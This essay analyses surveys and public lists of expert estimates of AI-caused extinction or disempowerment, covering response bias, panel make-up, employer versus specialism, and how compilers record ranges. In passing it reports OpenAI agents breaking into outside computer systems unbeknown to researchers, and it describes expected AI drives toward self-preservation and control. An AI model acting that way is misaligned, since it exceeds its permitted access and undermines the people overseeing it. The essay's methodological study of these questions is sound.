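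The effect of seniority is less clear. Grace and colleagues conclude that it has little effect on opinion, and the answers of highly cited authors support this. But the share of respondents who put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more falls from 54% among those with at least five years in their field to 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. The drop is modest, but it takes the share below half, so the median answer among the longest-serving researchers is below 5%. If these researchers were also less likely to reply, an unbiased survey might have had a slightly lower median.

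### Do safety enthusiasts produce the 5%?

Critics of ESPAI often suggest that people worried about AI are keener to fill in a survey about it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. She argues that safety researchers are too few to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer a safety researcher would very probably choose.

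A rough calculation supports her. Of every 100 respondents, about 58 gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. Suppose everyone in the 10.3% is a safety enthusiast and is among those 58. Without them, about 47.5 of the remaining 89.7 respondents, or 53%, gave at least 5%, so the median would still be 5% or more.

Grace also calculated the median for respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". These respondents had talked about it a few times at most and are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

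This evidence refutes the claim that enthusiasts created the 5% median, but it is weaker evidence that they didn't raise the mean. If the 10.3% gave an average answer of 50%, for example, removing them would lower the mean for the undated extinction question from 16.2% to about 12.3%.

Nonrespondents may also differ from respondents in ways unrelated to enthusiasm for AI safety. Some researchers may consider any forecast about smarter-than-human machines a waste of time. They would be more likely to delete the invitation, and might have given low estimates if they had responded.

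If the share giving at least 5% were nine or ten percentage points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, that would be enough to bring the median below 5%. Respondents make up 15% of the people Grace and colleagues reached. If 58% of them gave at least 5%, the share among everyone falls below half once fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same. The bias could also run the other way. On the undated question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If just under 51% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole list would be 10%.

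There is little evidence about people who declined to respond because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks instead of present problems. Grace infers from this that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of the whole list would still give at least 5%. That share of sceptics would have to reach about 16% to bring the median below 5%.

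Grace's conclusion therefore holds up well if it means that many ordinary AI researchers, not only a worried minority, give extinction or disempowerment a probability of several per cent. It is weaker as support for the exact number, because the true median for the people on the list could well be 3% or 10%.

### A larger survey with a 4% response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers had 53% more respondents than ESPAI but a response rate of only 4%. According to AI Impacts, the team also chose whom to survey in a way that was not transparent, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and does not seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. This account comes from the leader of a competing survey, who has an interest in the comparison, but she raises the right points to check.

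Having 53% more respondents doesn't make up for these weaknesses. More answers reduce random error, which was already small in ESPAI, but they don't correct the bias that comes from attracting the wrong mix of people.

However, ESPAI's higher response rate helps less than it seems to. At 15%, the overall median drops below 5% only if the share of non-respondents who would give at least 5% falls to about 49%. With the same answers and a 4% response rate, that share would have to fall to just under 50%. Both surveys' medians therefore depend almost entirely on what non-respondents think. Only a much higher response rate would change this. If 60% had responded, the share among non-respondents could fall as low as 38% before the median dropped below 5%.

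Few surveys of this size get a response rate near 60%. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The better reasons to trust ESPAI are that Grace and colleagues published how they compiled their list and examined who had not replied.

A high response rate does not guarantee a representative sample. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 129 of about 180 people in the room (roughly 72%) completed the first survey. But these people had already selected themselves by choosing to attend an evening talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Half of the 89 people who completed both surveys worked outside academia,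 and only four were undergraduates.

### The main survey populations compared

The table compares ESPAI and the Harvard audience with other groups. The XPT figures come from Hadshar, and the LEAP figures for an AI catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The safety leaders are 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

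| Population | Date | Number | Event and horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| XPT, AI experts | June–October 2022 | 30 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% |
| XPT, AI experts | June–October 2022 | 29 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% |
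| XPT, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP, experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP, experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP, experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
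| Harvard event audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded, no deadline | 40–60% band |

The gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters is the easiest to interpret because both groups answered the same questions in the same months, under the same rules and incentives. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was nearly eight times as high as the superforecasters', and that difference has to come from who was in each group.

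The safety leaders' median is five times ESPAI's, and differences between the questions explain little of the gap. The events are similar, and the safety leaders' question had a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered their answers if it had any effect. Their question also named no cause, so it covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from any cause and 5% from AI, so leaving out the cause might double an estimate, but it would not multiply it by five. The surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progress in that time may account for some of the rest.

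The answers also suggest a very different population from ESPAI's. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, which was the median in ESPAI. The mean was 34%, and nine people gave 70% or more. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already considered the risks serious. One participant in the discussion of the results argued that the organisers had chosen whom to invite partly on the basis of shared views. The 25% is useful evidence of what leading people in this community think, but it would be a mistake to include it in an aggregate as the view of AI experts in general.

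The Harvard audience's question differed more from ESPAI's, because it added a condition and offered answers in bands. But the organisers also asked, in the same words as two earlier polls, whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% in the 2023 YouGov poll of US voters and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted over those years, but a difference of more than 50 points between two groups connected with the same university is hard to explain without considering that the audience chose to attend.

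The XPT and LEAP defined a catastrophe in almost the same way, so their experts' estimates can be compared. The XPT's AI experts put its probability at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Nearly four years later, LEAP's experts gave 2% and 5%, although AI had become far more capable, which one might expect to raise the estimates. Experts in general may have become less worried, but the two projects recruited different people, and about 30 specialists in one tournament are a small sample from which to infer a trend. A line chart of the estimates would show expert concern falling by more than half, even if no expert had changed their mind.

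ESPAI's undated 5% and LEAP's 5% by 2100 refer to different events and time horizons, so the matching figures don't mean the two groups agree. If the groups answered each other's questions, their medians might be far apart.

### When superforecasters are the more worried group

Superforecasters were less worried than experts in the XPT, but this order depends on the event. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, also included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among members of the public.

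A plausible explanation is that superforecasters rely heavily on precedent. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks are common enough to make a harmful AI event seem likely over 24 years, but human extinction has no precedent. Whatever the reason, a single rule such as "superforecasters answer ten times lower" can't correct for the make-up of a panel, because a correction that suits extinction would make the estimate for smaller disasters worse.

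LEAP also shows how expectations about the speed of AI progress can affect estimates of catastrophe. The institute asked its experts to suppose that progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Two experts could agree on both figures and still have very different overall estimates because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. A panel that recruits mainly from companies racing to build such systems might therefore have a higher median just because its members expect faster progress.

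### Recruitment and drop-out in the XPT

The XPT required far more work from its participants than a 16-minute survey. Forecasters worked through four stages over several months, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats as well as people who study existential risk in general. Few experts have months to spare for such a project, and those who do may be unusually interested in catastrophic risk or open to unconventional ideas.

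There is some evidence of such a tilt. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long regarded AI as a major threat to humanity. This makes the experts a doubtful sample of AI researchers. It doesn't make them wrong, since people may join the movement because they have studied the risk and found it serious.

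The expert medians also come from small samples. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 with 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each median might have changed if the institute had sampled different people of the same kind.

| XPT group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
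| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The interval for AI experts is so wide that its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' interval. The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for error from recruiting an unrepresentative group.

Hadshar counts 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who gave a forecast for extinction from AI by 2100. Of these, 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts also completed a survey after the tournament, losses of 11% and 28%. Like unequal response rates, unequal losses change the mix of respondents. The ratio of superforecasters to AI experts rose from about 3.0 to about 3.7, so a median of everyone who remained would give superforecasters more influence and would tend to be lower.

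A group's median can also change when people drop out. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38% among everyone who gave a forecast, but 0.225% among those who also completed the later survey. The same restriction lowered the AI experts' median from 3% to 2%. Both medians fell without anyone changing a forecast. Someone who compared the full group's tournament forecasts with the smaller group's later answers could mistake this drop for a change of opinion.

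### Why debate did not remove the differences

In months of discussion during the XPT, neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved the other group's views very far, even though the institute offered prizes for good written arguments. If the groups had disagreed because each knew things the other did not, the discussion should have brought them closer. The final result still depended largely on who was in the tournament at the start.

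People with less settled opinions may change their estimates more easily. At the Harvard event, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates after about an hour of talk and discussion. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The numbers are small, and some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the results suggest that the median among newcomers depends partly on what they have just heard, while for specialists it depends mostly on which ones the organisers found.

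The Forecasting Research Institute later examined the disagreement more closely with 22 people it chose because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical participants, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain why one estimate was more than 160 times the other.

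A single median would be almost meaningless for such a group. If every concerned participant gives a higher answer than every sceptic, the pooled median will be an answer from whichever side has more participants, even if it has only one more. The organisers could move the median from a fraction of a per cent to several per cent or more by replacing one sceptic with a concerned participant.

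## Comparing independent, lab-affiliated and safety-specialist respondents

Readers of a doom estimate often want to know who pays the person giving it. A survey can help by publishing separate medians for *lab-affiliated* respondents, who work for a company that builds frontier AI models, and *independent* respondents, who do not. Sorting people this way is difficult, and there seems to be no sound comparison of the two groups. The surveys that come closest suggest that a person's specialism matters more than their employer.

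### One career under a two-way label

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, has been both lab-affiliated and independent. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports that he was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* covers his later moves.

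| Period | Post | Label if only employment by a lab counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Lab-affiliated |
| After 2021 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten its makers | Independent |
| From 2024 | US government's AI Safety Institute | Independent |
| From September 2026 | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit, while still advising the government | Independent |

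The last label would surprise most readers, because Christiano now sits on the committee with the final say over whether OpenAI releases a new model. It applies because a seat on a nonprofit's board is not a job at the company. He has agreed to stay out of the government's dealings with OpenAI and its evaluations of models, which suggests that the people involved saw a possible conflict. If a compiler widened the rule to include board seats, he would return to the lab group, along with his estimate of 15% for the next three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

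Moves like these can change both groups' medians. Suppose five lab employees answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and five independents answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The lab median is 10% and the independent median is 5%. The employee who answered 50% then resigns in protest and becomes an independent. Both groups now have a median of 7.5%, although nobody has changed their estimate.

### Coding employer, specialism and financial interest separately

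Someone compiling estimates can avoid most of these problems by recording employer, specialism and financial interest in separate columns. The employer column lists where the person worked on the day they answered, with past employers and board seats noted beside it. The specialism is the person's main work, so a safety specialist at Anthropic and one at a charity get the same code. Financial interest covers shares, salaries, grants, sponsorship and book sales. It needs a "not known" option because the compiler can't tell from a job title whether someone owns shares.

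Simon Fraser University uses a narrower rule in its chart, flagging a conflict of interest only for people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI. The university notes that the flag is not an accusation of dishonesty. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses ordinary employees with shares and independents with money at stake. For example, the commentator Hanania discussed ESPAI's latest results in a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, and asked job applicants to use his links so he would get credit.

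Separate columns also prevent a common error. Suppose safety specialists all answer 20%, wherever they work, and everyone else answers 4%.

| Group | Safety specialists | Others | Group median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-affiliated | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Independent | 1 | 4 | 4% |

If safety specialists give higher estimates than other respondents, the lab median could be five times the independent median simply because the lab group has a larger share of specialists. This could happen even if specialists inside and outside the labs agreed exactly, and non-specialists did too. It is a realistic concern because the lab employees who talk publicly about doom tend to come from safety teams.

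### Industry and academia in ESPAI

The 2023 ESPAI is the largest survey with a published split by type of employer. Grace and colleagues found the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in industry and academia. They also compared the two groups on the question about five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task.

| Outcome | Industry median | Academic median |
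|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits and gave the worst outcome the same median probability, 5%. The groups' estimates may still differ. So few respondents answered between 5% and 10% that a group's median could be 5% whether 35% or 49% of its members gave 10% or more.

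A bigger limitation is that "industry" covers every kind of company, so someone who builds recommendation systems for an online shop counts as much as someone training a frontier model. The labs' share of the survey is probably small. The December 2024 round had 1,580 respondents after exclusions, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's organisers suspect it under-represents frontier-company researchers. Frontier companies publish less and less at the venues where ESPAI finds its respondents. If that continues, ESPAI's industry group will represent lab staff even less well.

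ESPAI has no category for safety specialists either. The nearest is the group who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines, with its median of 9% instead of 5%. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of this group put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives the same group's median for that outcome as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of its members answered above 10%. At least one of the tables must contain an error, so the 71% is best left out of any comparison.

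### Safety researchers by employer in 2021

In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent a short survey to about 117 people in the field. The recipients worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, two university research centres and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

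| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Some of the 22 below | 26% | 21% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| No employer named | 17 | 35% | 45% |

Almost everyone on the list worked on AI risk, so this survey comes closer than ESPAI to comparing employers within one specialism. OpenAI's median was the same as the median for everyone outside MIRI who named an employer, but that group had only 22 people from several organisations and included OpenAI's own respondents. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer. Without the five people from MIRI, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

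Lab staff can look unusually worried or unusually calm, depending on which independent respondents they are compared with. MIRI doesn't build frontier models, so its staff count as independent, and they were far more worried than the respondents from OpenAI. ESPAI's academics are also independent, and their 5% is far below the OpenAI respondents' 26%, although the two groups answered different questions.

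A second survey from 2021, with 75 respondents, reached many of the same organisations. Its median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% in the other, smaller survey, and its mean was 23%. The difference is odd because the second survey also counted catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, which should have raised the answers. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff made up 19% in the smaller survey and 2% in the second, but even without them the median for this group in the smaller survey was 26%.

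The format may explain more of the gap. The larger survey offered a menu of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem normal. The smaller survey left a blank space for the answer, and readers later disagreed about whether its phrase "drastically less" would cover losing a tenth of the future's value. Some of its respondents also knew that its organiser considered the risk high. Because two surveys of overlapping communities differed threefold, a difference of a few points between respondents with different employers is weak evidence that the employer affects the estimate.

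### Field's two clusters of opinion

A later survey directly compares safety researchers with academics and people in industry. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Despite the title, the published results contain no p(doom) medians. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the averages for four of them.

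| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry respondents gave similar answers, and safety researchers differed sharply from both. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% in AI safety. These percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 111, but they fit a total of 86, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the 0.3-point gap between industry and academia on the first statement, but not the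 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers. However, most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the study, so they may not be typical of their field.

Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought humans could switch off a misbehaving system, and considered the risks overstated. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps, since at least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% agreed) and that such risks are overstated (43% agreed).

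Field also measured how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

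The evidence that reading about AI makes people more worried is weak. The correlation between familiarity and respondents' answers was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their opinions afterwards, though a few pages may be too little to test the idea properly.

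### Whether lab staff exaggerate or play down the risk

Many people suspected that Evan Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% was marketing for Anthropic, because calling a product potentially catastrophic implies that it is powerful. Axios notes that the company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. If lab staff inflate their estimates for this reason, they should give higher answers than independents with the same specialism. OpenAI's respondents did not give higher answers in 2021, and neither ESPAI nor Field found more fear in industry than in academia. But these answers were given anonymously, where they could not serve as marketing, so they are weak evidence about public statements. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which makes the marketing explanation less plausible.

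Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accuses both companies of downplaying the potential power of what they are building, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Employees may also keep their estimates low to avoid embarrassing their employer or inviting regulation. If so, their anonymous estimates should be higher.

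The smaller 2021 survey offers some support for this. Respondents who left their employer blank had a median of 35%, compared with 26% for those who named one other than MIRI. The survey's results were also higher than most of about fifteen earlier estimates, many of which came from people at the same organisations. But some who left the question blank may have worked at MIRI, and three other anonymous surveys had produced lower figures. The fear of sounding extreme also isn't limited to lab staff. One participant in an earlier anonymous survey of AI risk researchers recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected respected colleagues to answer 10%.

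Lab staff may also know more, since they work with unreleased models and see test results that outsiders don't. This deserves some weight, but they don't see everything. Raj reports that OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's own researchers knowing. Employees may also be no better than anyone else at predicting how governments and rival companies will behave. The best test would be to compare staff and outsiders on questions with known answers, such as what AI could do a year later, though accuracy on those questions might not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

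Alternatively, people may have chosen their jobs partly because of views they already held. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former lab employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show how common such choices are.

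If researchers mostly choose careers based on their views, safety specialists should differ from other researchers much more than industry differs from academia. Field's averages have that pattern, which makes this the best supported of the explanations. The others could also be true, since a person could join a lab's safety team because they were worried, learn something there that worried them more, and still tone down their estimate in public.

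### Outsiders' motives

Independent respondents can also gain from exaggeration. Safety charities and campaign groups can raise money more easily if donors think the danger is great. In the larger 2021 survey, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%, but it rose to 25% if people aligned with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance. Many respondents came from organisations close to those movements, so they had an interest in believing the work was valuable, though they may be right.

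High estimates can come from people with no obvious financial interest in fear of AI. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

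A survey's funding can raise the same suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 ESPAI. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it is less convincing against the possibility that people who take the risk seriously are more likely to run such surveys and might word the questions accordingly. Grace and colleagues registered their questions and planned analysis in advance, which limits how far they could adjust the results afterwards but doesn't make the questions neutral.

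Other outsiders have reasons to give low estimates. An academic who studies biased algorithms may worry that talk of extinction will draw money and attention away from present harms. A scientist may fear sounding alarmist. None of these surveys can measure how often such pressures change answers, because they don't record what respondents would have said otherwise.

Outsiders' views also affect their careers. Some people stay out of the labs because they think the work is too dangerous, and others because they think AI is overhyped. A group called "independent" will include both, so its median may fall in a range that few of its members would choose.

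### What follows from a gap between groups

If a good survey found a median of 10% among lab staff and 3% among independents, the gap wouldn't show which group was right. The staff might have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, or labs might attract people who are already worried. The true risk could also be higher than 10% or lower than 3%. Evidence of a motive is a reason to check someone's argument, but it can't show that their estimate is wrong. Equal medians wouldn't prove that both groups were unbiased, since inside knowledge might raise the staff's estimates by as much as loyalty lowered them.

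Small samples make it hard to establish any gap between groups. In the 2023 ESPAI, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If a researcher drew two random groups of 25 people from a large population with that same share, then nearly half the time one group's median would be at least 10% and the other's would be lower, usually 5%. The researcher could label one group "lab-affiliated" and the other "independent" and report that one was twice as worried, although the labels meant nothing. Field's safety and industry groups and the OpenAI and MIRI groups from 2021 all had fewer than 25 members.

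A reliable comparison needs far more people. If 47% of independents and 57% of lab staff would estimate the risk at 10% or more, a researcher would need nearly 400 respondents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Comparing safety specialists inside and outside the labs would require about as many per group, and there may not be enough willing specialists.

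## Recording published statements in a list or database

People who compile public statements about AI doom have to work out which event and time period each speaker meant. They do this in different ways, so the same person can have quite different figures in two lists.

### Five collections

Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, published the earliest of the main collections, a database of existential risk estimates, in 2020. According to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Aird combined estimates from a literature review by Beard, Rowe and Fox with others from elsewhere. He had noticed that people kept citing one informal survey from 2008, and he hoped that a wide range of figures would reduce its influence on them.

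Aird converts every estimate to a percentage but keeps the speaker's expression in brackets, and he puts conditional estimates on a separate sheet. He admits in his notes that it is often hard to tell what someone was estimating and that he may have misread some estimates. He also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had seen each other's figures. He last updated the notes in May 2023.

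PauseAI made its list for the general public. Each name has one percentage, which links to the source, and some have a short note. The list also includes other dangers between the names for comparison, such as Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest. Anyone copying the list into a spreadsheet has to delete these entries.

Wikipedia's table lists estimates from 39 people, most with a date and a reference, and its footnotes include many of the conditions and definitions. Anyone can edit the table, and a copy of an earlier version has one entry at −60%, presumably a mistake or a prank.

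Globaia is stricter. It removed every figure it could not trace to the person's own words, and its chart uses a different marker shape for each of the four questions speakers were answering. Someone who has never given a number appears in a separate band, with a quotation instead of a marker. A dashed arrow shows that a speaker has revised an estimate.

Simon Fraser University sorts speakers into four groups, ranging from those who think external control of AI is enough to those who think alignment is unsolvable. It also flags conflicts of interest. The grouping helps a reader see why two people disagree. But the compilers had to judge each person's reasoning from interviews and posts, and those judgments are harder for an outsider to check than a number.

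### Three statements, field by field

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term and then gave a figure. A year later Evan Hubinger posted his estimate on X, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes in full. Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures in a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, which evaluates AI models.

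| Field | Amodei | Hubinger | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 September 2025 | 8 September 2026 | 27 June 2024 |
| Event, in the speaker's words | Things go "really, really badly" | AI kills "all humans" | "The existential threat" |
| Deadline | None | Within a decade, so by September 2036 | None |
| Condition | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Number | 25% | More than 10% | More than 50%, and 10–20% |
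| Type of number | Single figure | Lower bound | Lower bound, and a range |
| Whose view | His own | His own | His own impression, and a view adjusted for other people's |

A blank field shows that the speaker left that detail unspecified. Amodei gave no deadline, so a compiler who enters "by 2100" because most surveys use that date has invented part of his estimate.

Hinton should have two rows because he gave two estimates. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that a figure of 10–20% "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". Wikipedia's table includes both. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the first half of his answer, so a reader would conclude that he thinks doom is more likely than not.

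Hinton's lower, adjusted figure is probably the better guide to how he would act. For an aggregate, his own impression is better, because the adjusted figure already includes his colleagues' opinions. If some of those colleagues are also on the list, the compiler counts their opinions twice, and the list shows more agreement than there was before they talked to each other. Few speakers say which kind of estimate they are giving, so for most people this field will be "not known".

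### Ranges and bounds

Fourteen of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's table are ranges, and calculating a median requires one number from each. The next table covers the ten people whom Wikipedia's editors describe as current or former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It counts each bound at its stated value, so "more than 10%" becomes 10%.

| Person | Entry | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
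|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | >0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 10% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Demis Hassabis | >0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Shane Legg | 5–50% | 5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Benjamin Mann | 0–10% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
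| Emmett Shear | 5–50% | 5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| **Median** | | **7.5%** | **22.5%** | **37.5%** |

The median of the high ends is five times the median of the low ends, even though both columns are based on the same statements by the same ten people. The gap is smaller for the whole table, where most entries are single figures or bounds. With Hinton at 10–20%, the medians for all 39 people are 10%, 17.5% and 20%.

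Recording a range as its midpoint assumes that the range is one person's uncertainty about one event, and often it isn't. Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom, according to a footnote in Wikipedia's table, so the midpoint of 27.5% would not answer any question he was asked. Leike's range came from an interviewer, who guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. *If Anyone Builds It* shows that Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. Recording this as 50% credits him with an estimate he avoided making.

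Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is also listed at 10–90%. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This range describes which opinions he considers reasonable. An older copy of Wikipedia's table lists him at 50%, the midpoint of that range.

A bound makes the median uncertain only when the person's actual estimate could fall on either side of the median. Eliezer Yudkowsky's ">95%" could mean 96% or 99.9% without affecting a median of 20%. But if Hubinger's ">10%" meant 60%, the midpoint median for the ten lab staff would be 27.5%, not 22.5%. The entries for Altman and Hassabis, "more than 0%", cause the most trouble because they exclude almost nothing. Altman also said the risk is big enough to take seriously, which suggests he didn't mean a figure close to zero. Without these two entries, the three medians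 rise to 10%, 27.5% and 50%.

A compiler can record a range without reducing it to one number by storing the low and high ends in separate columns, with a note on what the range means. Users of the data can then calculate the median in several ways and report how much it changes.

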